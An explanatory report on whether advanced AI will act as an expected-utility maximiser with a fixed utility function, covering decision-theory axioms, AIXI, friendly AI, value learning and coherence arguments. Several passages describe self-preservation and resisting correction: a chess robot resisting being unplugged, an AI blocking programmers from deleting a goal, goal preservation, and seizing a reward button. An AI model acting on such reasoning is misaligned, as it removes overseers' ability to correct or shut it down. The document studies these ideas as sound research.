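# Expected-utility agents with fixed utility functions as models of advanced AI, and the objections to them

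## What it means for an AI to have a fixed utility function

An expected-utility agent is an idealised decision-maker. It gives every possible outcome a number, works out the average number it can expect from each available action, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists and philosophers developed the idea in the twentieth century as an account of rational choice by people, and researchers concerned with very capable AI later adopted it. Some predicted that a sufficiently capable machine would come to behave like such an agent whatever its original design. Others hoped to write down one good set of numbers and build a safe machine around it. Both groups usually also assumed that the numbers stay the same for as long as the machine runs, which the textbook theory does not require.

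An agent's utility function is the rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. It can score single outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, or whole histories of the world. "Utility" here doesn't imply usefulness or pleasure, so a function that scored worlds by how many blue doors they contained would qualify. Similarly, when this report says that a machine "prefers" something, it doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

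### From numbers to a choice

Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, has three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining them. The rule is a weighted sum. For an action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to each state, and U is the utility of what the action would lead to in that state. Beliefs enter only through P and values only through U.

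Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a robot police officer that sees a gunman aim at a victim. Its designer has assigned a utility of 1.0 to nobody being shot, 0.6 to only the victim being wounded, and 0.2 to only the victim dying. If the robot holds fire, it gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so holding fire has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.36. If it shoots, the most likely result, with a probability of 0.7, is a dead gunman and an unharmed victim, which the designer valued at 0.8. With the less likely results included, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764, so the robot shoots. If the designer had valued a dead gunman and an unharmed victim at 0.2 instead, the expected utility of shooting would have been 0.344, and the robot would have held fire even though its beliefs were the same.

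### Where the numbers come from

A designer can simply write numbers down. The theory's more surprising part runs the other way, from an agent's choices to its numbers.

Comparing gambles by their average utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because the distances between the utilities must also be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could be relabelled as a 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and reverse the result.

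Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distances between an agent's utilities. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We offer it a choice between B for certain and a gamble on A or C, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. Suppose this happens at a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An even gamble between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5, so we can predict that the agent will prefer B to that gamble before we offer it the choice.

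The choice of 1 and 0 as the utilities of A and C was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives A, B and C utilities of 5, 3.4 and 1, and the even gamble an expected utility of 3, but the agent's choices stay the same. This is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and without further assumptions we can't compare two agents' utilities to tell which agent cares more.

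### The four axioms

All this assumed that the agent judges gambles by their expected utility. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for that to be true. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent. The lottery pL + (1−p)M leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise.

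| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery exactly matches anything ranked between them. | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone. | If L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every N and every p above 0 |

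The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except that it can be multiplied by any positive number and have any constant added to it. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

The reasoning behind it starts with continuity, which implies that every outcome has a matching gamble between the best outcome and the worst, like the 60–40 gamble that matched B. Independence implies that swapping an outcome inside a lottery for its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the ranking. Making this swap for every outcome reduces any lottery to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries where it is higher.

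All of the axioms can be disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one by one, even though together they are certain to leave it worse off. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10, though most of them would take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

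Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. People choose between two options whose payouts depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The first pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is then cut to nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the second option. Independence requires that the 66 tickets make no difference to the choice, because they pay the same under both options before and after the change. No utility function over amounts of money can produce both choices.

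### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness looks the least objectionable of the four, and much of the later argument depends on it. Whether every agent has complete preferences depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, as many economists have held, then completeness is almost automatic, because an agent offered two things has to end up with one of them or with neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may lack that judgement. For example, someone might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and toss a coin if forced to choose.

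An agent may toss a coin between two options because it is indifferent between them or because it has a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gains an eleventh. Now suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If so, it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Hibbard describes the contrast as "don't know" versus "don't care".

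No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher utility than the album, and the agent would have to prefer it. If the egg and the album had different utilities, the agent would already prefer one of them. The choice-based reading does not help much. On that reading, an agent that might pick either the egg or the album, and either the album or the egg plus a dollar, is indifferent in both cases. But it always picks the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, so its preferences are not transitive.

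Hibbard thinks an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no way to decide between two actions, and takes this as a reason to build AI with complete preferences. This inference seems too quick, since the agent can pick arbitrarily or follow a further rule for such cases without becoming indifferent, and people with incomplete preferences manage to choose. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are very common in ordinary life, yet orthodox decision theory treats the people who have them as irrational and offers them no advice.

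### An agent that acts over time

The robot police officer made only one decision. For a machine that keeps acting, theorists use a model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action given any history.

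*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines utility as a sum over time. Each step contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history up to that point, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a gain ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same gain now. To choose an action, the agent considers every percept that might follow, its best reply to each, every percept that might follow that reply, and so on. It then averages the resulting utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the percepts. Hibbard compares this to looking ahead in chess, with the environment as the other player.

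*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a toy example that shows why looking ahead matters. One action always pays 1. The other pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the payment arrives. If the first step's payment is weighted by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1, while always taking the risky one is worth only 2/3.

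The payments in that example are rewards, numbers the agent receives from outside as part of its percept. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by scoring what they do, the reward serves as the utility at each step. In general, a utility function belongs to the agent and need not be based on rewards. It can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions.

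Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* first described AIXI, the extreme case of the model, in 2000. AIXI starts with no information about its environment. It treats every computer program that could be generating its percepts as a hypothesis, and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. It discards programs that contradict its percepts so far. Then it plans as above, using the weighted predictions of the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

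AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those starting weights. Many agents could do better than AIXI in a particular environment. Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because it would start driving without any knowledge of roads.

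Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to search through all programs, and the search would never end, since no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish running. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, with hardware that somebody could damage or code that somebody could edit, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues point to 2025 work by Meulemans and colleagues that extends the theory to agents embedded in their environment alongside others like themselves.

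AIXI pursues only reward, so Wyeth and Hutter generalised it to utility functions over entire histories. They proved that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the total utility only slightly. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent must press a button once, gets higher utility the longer it waits, and gets nothing if it never presses. It has no best policy because, whenever it presses, pressing a moment later would have given it higher utility.

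### Four claims that often travel together

The claim that an AI has a fixed utility function can mean that it contains a utility function, that it acts as if it had one, that it has only one, or that its utility function never changes. Writers on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

An AI may contain a utility function as an actual component, as a chess program does when it scores positions and plays towards the highest score. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require such a component. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is an as-if maximiser, meaning that it "behaves as if" it were maximising expected utility (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), even if it contains nothing that looks like a table of values or a sum. A commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* gives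 the Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, as an example of a system with no separate modules for working out what is true and deciding what to do.

Conversely, an AI's explicit objective can fail to govern what it does. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward function often does not pursue that reward once deployed, especially in circumstances unlike its training.

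The coherence argument is the main theoretical reason for expecting capable AI to be an expected-utility agent. On this argument, capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none, and their behaviour will therefore fit a utility function. Even if this is right, it establishes only as-if maximisation, not how the agent works internally. It may also put little constraint on behaviour, because any behaviour fits some utility function if there is no limit on what the function can depend on.

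The claim that an AI has only one utility function is about how the parts of the whole system fit together. Imagine a delivery company's AI in which one part scores plans by cost and another by delay. If the designers have fixed a rate of exchange between money and minutes, the system makes every decision using one combined score, and it has a central utility function. If they have not, each part may maximise its own score well while the system as a whole has a preferential gap between a cheap, slow route and an expensive, fast one.

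A utility function is fixed, in the sense used here, if the agent never replaces it through learning, reasoning or self-modification. Much else about the agent can still change. AIXI revises its beliefs at every step and may act quite differently on its thousandth day than on its first, but it is still maximizing the same discounted sum of rewards. Similarly, an assistant built to give its users what they want can keep learning what that is without its utility function changing, as long as it revises only its estimate of what they want and not the rule that it should give them what they want.

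Everitt and colleagues make this precise by letting each action both affect the world and select the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent with a fixed function selects its present function every time. The four axioms do not require this, because they only constrain an agent's preferences at a given moment. An agent could satisfy all four with one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday. The case for expecting an AI to keep its function therefore needs a further premise. The usual one is goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to keep its present goals from being changed, because those goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them.

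## The proposal to build friendly AI around one utility function

If a capable AI will tend to keep whatever goals it starts with, its designers could choose a good utility function, build a system that bases every decision on it, and rely on the system to protect the function as it becomes more capable. This was the plan behind "friendly AI", a term that, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values. Yudkowsky developed the plan at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers there thought that an AI able to improve its own design might become too powerful for anyone to stop, so they wanted it to have good goals before that happened.

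### One goal at the top

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed an AI that would value only "Friendliness" for its own sake. It would pursue anything else only as far as it predicted that doing so would lead to Friendliness. For example, programmers might want an AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the people nearby. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to do this by making self-improvement a separate goal with a large weight. The programmers want the AI to improve because a more capable AI could do more for people, so the AI should value self-improvement for that reason too. With a separate goal, it might keep improving itself after this had stopped helping anyone.

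Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that adding rules from outside would not work either, because a very capable AI would treat a rule that was not among its goals as an obstacle. It could delete the code that held the rule, or build a new machine without the rule.

Yudkowsky wanted the content of Friendliness to come from what people have in common rather than from the programmers' own opinions. His idea was to superimpose the preferences of everyone on Earth. Selfish preferences would largely cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours a different person, while altruistic preferences would reinforce one another. This seems right for plain selfishness, but a prejudice that most people shared would not cancel out.

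### Why a simple function would fail

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) replies to the many people who heard about the problem of building friendly AI and proposed a utility function with only one ingredient. In one example, a person wants a superintelligence to maximise complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, this person answers that the AI would notice how complex the relationship is and encourage it. But an AI that was really maximising complexity would then look for something more complex. And someone who recommends complexity because it would protect parental love evidently values the love itself.

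Yudkowsky thought that people have many values that do not derive from one another, and that nobody should expect to compress them into a short formula. A utility function can have as many terms as its designer likes, but the danger is that the designer will leave some out. A missing value has a weight of zero, so the AI would give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the function counts. Yudkowsky's example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots keep people from harm and take away their liberty.

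Muehlhauser and Helm tested moral theories by imagining a genie that would enforce one of them, literally and with enormous power, throughout the universe. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. One told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

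These cases appeal to intuition, so Muehlhauser and Helm also looked for evidence in psychology. In one experiment, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their choices, so it is a reason not to trust a list of values that somebody has written down, but it is weaker evidence that the values themselves are complex.

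### Coherent extrapolated volition

Instead of a list, Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a procedure for working out what people want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want with that knowledge his volition.

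Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60%. Preventing a future would take less agreement than steering people into one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky decided within days that the detailed rules about agreement did not need to be in the initial design.

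He also wanted people to be able to correct the design, because he expected an AI with a constant utility function to stop anyone from tampering with it. CEV was therefore only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people wanted in its place. The AI would replace itself with a different procedure if they wanted one, and shut down if they wanted no such AI. The plan fixed the instruction to find out what people would want on reflection, not the morality of 2004, and even that instruction would last only until their extrapolated wishes called for something else.

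Muehlhauser and Helm recommended the same general approach, partly because it allows for moral progress and might remove some of the contradictions in people's present values. They suggested that researchers might start by extracting a consistent "hidden" utility function from the brain. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, and the one that handles deliberate planning might contain such a function, which cruder systems keep from showing in behaviour. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, writing that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions" and that any such function would therefore fit people's decisions imperfectly.

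### Why not use a reward signal?

AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, maximises a reward that arrives through its inputs. The designers of friendly AI wanted to avoid this design. Suppose users press a button to reward an AI whenever it pleases them, and the AI's goal is to maximise that reward. Pleasing them is a good way to do this only while they control the button. Yudkowsky warned that a powerful AI of this kind might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers recording its total reward.

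Muehlhauser and Helm therefore had in mind a utility function over states of the world. An AI with such a function would judge a plan to seize the button by its effects on people, and the plan would score badly even though it produced many button presses.

An AI cannot observe the state of the world directly, so it has to apply its utility function to an estimate of that state. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard describes an agent that finds the program that best explains its history of actions and observations, and uses it as a model of the environment. The agent assigns a utility to each sequence of hidden states that fits its observations, then averages these utilities, weighted by probability. If a patient has recovered with probability 2/3, and recovery has a utility of 1 and no recovery a utility of 0, the agent gives its present situation a utility of 2/3. Hibbard argues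 that such an agent has less reason to corrupt its own inputs, because it needs accurate observations to sharpen its estimates.

### Learning which function is right

The designers would still need a utility function that nobody knows how to write. *Creating Friendly AI* had already proposed that the AI should be unsure of its own goals. Suppose an AI is certain that it has three goals, and the programmers try to delete one. The AI predicts that it will achieve all three if it blocks the change and only two otherwise, so it blocks the change. Yudkowsky's solution was to have the AI treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' statements as evidence. In his example, an AI is 90% confident that something is Friendly, and it knows that programmers object to most unfriendly things but almost never to Friendly ones. If they object, it becomes 99.9% confident that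 the thing is unfriendly.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, developed a general version of this idea, now called value learning. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability, which it updates as its history grows. The value of a possible future history h is the average

V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the sum runs over the candidate functions U. The agent takes the action with the highest expected V. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but is not sure whether its owner wants it at home or at work.

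Suppose an agent has two candidate utility functions, U₁ and U₂. Action a scores 10 under U₁ and −50 under U₂, while action b scores 4 under both. If the agent gives U₁ a probability of 0.7, a has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, and the agent chooses b. If further evidence raises the probability to 0.95, the expected utility of a becomes 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, and the agent chooses a. The two actions are equally good at a probability of 0.9. The last column of the table shows how much the agent's expected utility would rise if it could first find out for certain which function was right.

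| Probability of U₁ | Value of a | Value of b | Choice | Gain from finding out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −8 | 4 | b | 4.2 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 | either | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 4 | a | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 4 | a | 0.54 |

The agent behaves completely differently in the third row than in the first, but it maximises the same weighted average throughout. That average is a utility function over histories, so the agent still has a fixed utility function.

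The gains in the last column give the agent a reason to ask questions before acting. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved a broader result of this kind, that under broad conditions it has positive expected utility for an agent to pause and refine its own values. In the example, though, the agent has almost no reason to ask once it is nearly certain, whether or not its certainty is justified.

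Value learning also requires the candidate functions to share a scale. Dividing every utility by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent with one utility function. But if we divide only U₂'s numbers by ten, at a probability of 0.7 action a is worth 5.5 and action b about 2.9, so the agent chooses a instead of b. The designers therefore have to decide how much a unit of one function is worth in units of another, and observing the agent's surroundings can't determine this. Hibbard met the same problem when combining different people's utilities, and assumed that limiting each person's scores to between 0 and 1 would make them comparable.

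An agent might also interfere with its own learning. If the owner's home is closer than the office, the drone might do better by persuading the owner to say "home". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that manipulate how they acquire values. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions, but noted that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of this kind.

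Hibbard's proposal deals with a related danger, that an AI might change people to make them easier to satisfy. He divides the work between two agents. The first only observes people and builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. The second acts, and it scores possible futures by how the modelled people would rate them, with extra weight on raising the lowest ratings. The models represent everyone as they were when the second agent started work, so it gains nothing by changing people later. But this also means the AI ignores any moral progress people make after that date, unless it updates the models.

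### Russell's assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues reached a similar design. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that share one reward function, which is the human's. The robot doesn't know the function at first and has to learn it from what the human does. Researchers now call such games assistance games. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a human who acts as if alone and infers the human's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not the best way to play the game. The best solutions involve a human who actively teaches and a robot that actively learns.

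*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that a human may want to turn off. The robot tries to maximise a reward it cannot observe, so it has a reason to accept correction from someone who knows more about that reward. But a robot that is more uncertain than it needs to be serves the human less well.

Like Dewey's value learner, the assistance proposal combines a fixed rule with a changing estimate of what the human wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the proposal allows for uncertainty about which utility function the human has, but still assumes that the human has one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true function for the robot to find. If a person has a preferential gap between two careers, for example, there might be no utility function that fits the evidence, however much of it the robot collects.

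### What the design has to deliver

The plan needs a correct utility function, or at least a correct procedure for finding one. Muehlhauser and Helm listed what they did not know about extrapolating values: which procedure to use, whose values to start from, how far different people's values would converge, and whether any computer could carry out the calculation. Value learning raises much the same questions, because someone has to choose the learner's candidate utility functions and decide what counts as evidence for them.

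The utility function must also refer to something in the world outside the AI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose goal was to achieve whatever its concept of Friendliness contained could replace the contents with something easier to achieve. An AI that pursued a fixed description of Friendliness would have no reason to do this, but it would resist the programmers' corrections. He wanted the AI to treat its description as an approximation of the real thing and pursue the real thing. If a plan had a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description had a 90% chance of being right, the AI would give the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. This requires the AI's concept of Friendliness to keep referring to the same thing as its understanding of the world changes.

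Finally, the AI has to keep the same utility function when it rewrites itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that this was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", and that the hard part was designing a goal that would not wipe out humanity. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm still considered it an open question how confident anyone could be that a machine would keep its values as it improved itself. Preserving the function would also make an early mistake permanent. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity included building an AI that reliably preserved its goal through every improvement, without first understanding enough to choose the right goal.

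## The case that capable AI will come to act as a utility maximiser

Some people who worried about powerful AI predicted that a sufficiently capable AI would end up acting like an expected-utility agent, even if its designers did not follow the friendly AI plan and had never considered utility functions.

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on AI that could improve itself, gave an early version of the case. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Omohundro argued that almost all such systems, once powerful enough, would converge on the same architecture as they learned and improved themselves. Even a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being unplugged, because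 it could not play chess while unplugged.

### From axioms to losses

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms about preferences. Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, so he asked what an AI would lose by violating them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he defined a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources without any benefit from the system's own point of view.

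Circular preferences create the simplest vulnerability. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. It starts with an apple and a dollar. After three trades it has the apple back and 97 cents, and after ninety-nine trades it has the apple and one cent. It could have kept the apple and the dollar by refusing to trade, so it has followed a dominated strategy. No utility function fits its choices, because the function would have to rank the banana above the apple, the carrot above the banana, and the apple above the carrot.

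The coherence argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. If no combination of a utility function and probabilities fits an agent's choices, then there are situations in which the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
2. Strong and general pressure to perform well tends to remove dominated strategies, at least where a better alternative is easy to find.
3. A highly capable AI will have come under such pressure from its makers, from competition or from its own efforts to improve.
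4. Therefore, a highly capable AI will act, at least approximately, as if it were maximising expected utility.

Supporters of the argument usually call the first premise a theorem, or a family of theorems, and state the rest as tendencies. In its summary, the research group AI Impacts writes that advanced AI "will tend to" avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards, and will therefore "roughly" maximise expected utility.

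### Trade-offs and gambles

Avoiding circular preferences requires only a consistent ranking. An expected-utility agent also needs consistent rates of exchange between the things it values and a consistent way of handling risk. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) tries to show that lacking either also leaves an agent worse off.

In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. No single rate of exchange explains these trades, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three apples fewer than she started with and no more oranges, so she has lost out however much she likes oranges.

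A similar argument applies to the weights an agent gives to uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent gives a coin a weight of 0.6 for landing heads and 0.7 for landing tails. Yudkowsky offers it a gamble in exchange for one apple, and the gamble returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. The agent values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. If its weights added up to only 0.9, it would refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because it would value the 1.1 apples at 0.99. To avoid both mistakes, the agent needs weights that add up to 1, as probabilities do.

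Yudkowsky also describes a way to take money from people who choose as Allais's subjects did. In his version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss first decides whether the person gets to play. A switch sets which prize is on offer, and it starts at the certain million. Before the coin toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back, and end up two cents poorer than if they had left the switch alone. If the toss ends the game, they have wasted one penny.

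These examples make the first premise plausible without proving it. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that they are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He thinks the real argument is the complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, but admits that he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Under the theorem, roughly, any rule for acting on observations either matches the choices of an agent that starts with some probabilities and updates them correctly, or does strictly worse than a rule that does.

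The premise is still disputed, and *There are no coherence theorems* rejects it. In Yudkowsky's switch example, someone who foresaw the second payment might never make the first. Omohundro noted that his theorem requires an agent to be able to compare all possible outcomes. He considered this reasonable because the agent may have to choose between any two of them, but an agent with a preferential gap can also make that choice.

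### What would remove the losses

Even if every incoherent agent has some vulnerability, an agent might never meet the situation that exposes its own. Omohundro recalled a bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his car and took it for a rival. The bird flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this behaviour because it removes only mistakes that animals make, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers.

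Omohundro expected that a self-improving AI could find weaknesses in its own program before anything exploited them, and would have a reason to fix each one unless the repair took too many resources. He thought the economic theory of rational choice would therefore describe AI better than it describes people.

Pressure to maximise utility could also come from outside the AI. Its programmers would not want it to waste money going in circles, and rivals could profit from its inconsistencies. Levine says only that competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, whatever their original design.

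No real machine could become perfectly coherent, because checking every choice against every other would take too much computation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* therefore claims only that strong and general optimisation should have removed any inconsistency that people could predict. A machine far more capable than people might still waste resources in ways too complicated for them to notice, but it would look coherent to them. This claim is easier to defend than one of perfect coherence, but inconsistencies that people cannot predict could still have important effects.

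The third premise is also open to doubt. An AI might become powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, without any process that searched for and removed its inconsistencies. Yudkowsky estimated a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have come under strong, general optimisation pressure.

### Large effects need consistent actions

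Another argument for the same conclusion is that an agent usually has to take many actions whose effects add up if it is to have a large effect on the world. If it spends half its time undoing what it did in the other half, it will achieve little, however clever each action is.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a limited budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If Robert pays only for the transplant, he saves one life, when $110,000 of that money would have saved 103. To save the most lives, he has to fund the options that save the most per dollar, apart from complications when an option costs more than he has left. His choices will then look as if he had put a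 single price on a life.

On this argument, coherence is a matter of degree. The more an agent achieves with given resources, the less it can be wasting on conflicting actions, and the closer its behaviour must be to maximising something. An observer could therefore infer some coherence from the results, without knowing how the agent works or whether anyone has tried to exploit it. But the inference covers only the actions that contributed to those results. A company might build railways across a continent efficiently while its policies on everything else contradicted one another.

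### Why shifting goals might settle

None of this rules out an agent that coherently pursues one goal this month and a different one next month. Some proponents of the predictive view argue that capable agents would tend to stop such changes.

Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf has very different goals. The two are like rival agents who take turns controlling one body. If Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Once Alice is capable enough, she has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and a capable enough werewolf has a reason to stop her.

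They might also strike a bargain. Suppose each would score 10 a month by its own standards if it always got its way, but scores only 2 while they undo each other's work. If a compromise would give each 5, both do better by accepting it. Both also have a reason to make it permanent by becoming a single agent whose utility function combines their goals.

Neither Alice nor the werewolf needs to start with a stable goal. Each wants its own goals to last, so they agree that stability would be good and disagree only about which goals to make stable. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that began with a shifting collection of drives and later learned to modify itself, which would explain how a fixed utility function could arise in a system that started without one.

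The argument assumes that each version of the agent cares about what happens after its turn ends. A werewolf that cared only about tonight's hunt would have no reason to control what Alice did tomorrow. Each version must also foresee the change and be able to prevent it or bargain over it. The argument therefore supports a tendency among capable agents with long-term goals, and its proponents do not call it a theorem.

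### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent with goals about the future usually has a reason to keep them. The standard example is Gandhi, who does not want anyone to commit murder. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. He might be glad afterwards if he took it, but he decides whether to take it based on the goals he has now.

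In a 2007 talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend, Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI and compared it to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person can imagine a future self who is addicted and blissfully happy, and still think that life would be terrible. An AI would similarly use its present utility function to judge any proposal to replace that function. A machine that valued books, for example, would expect that adopting a goal of burning books would leave the world with fewer of them.

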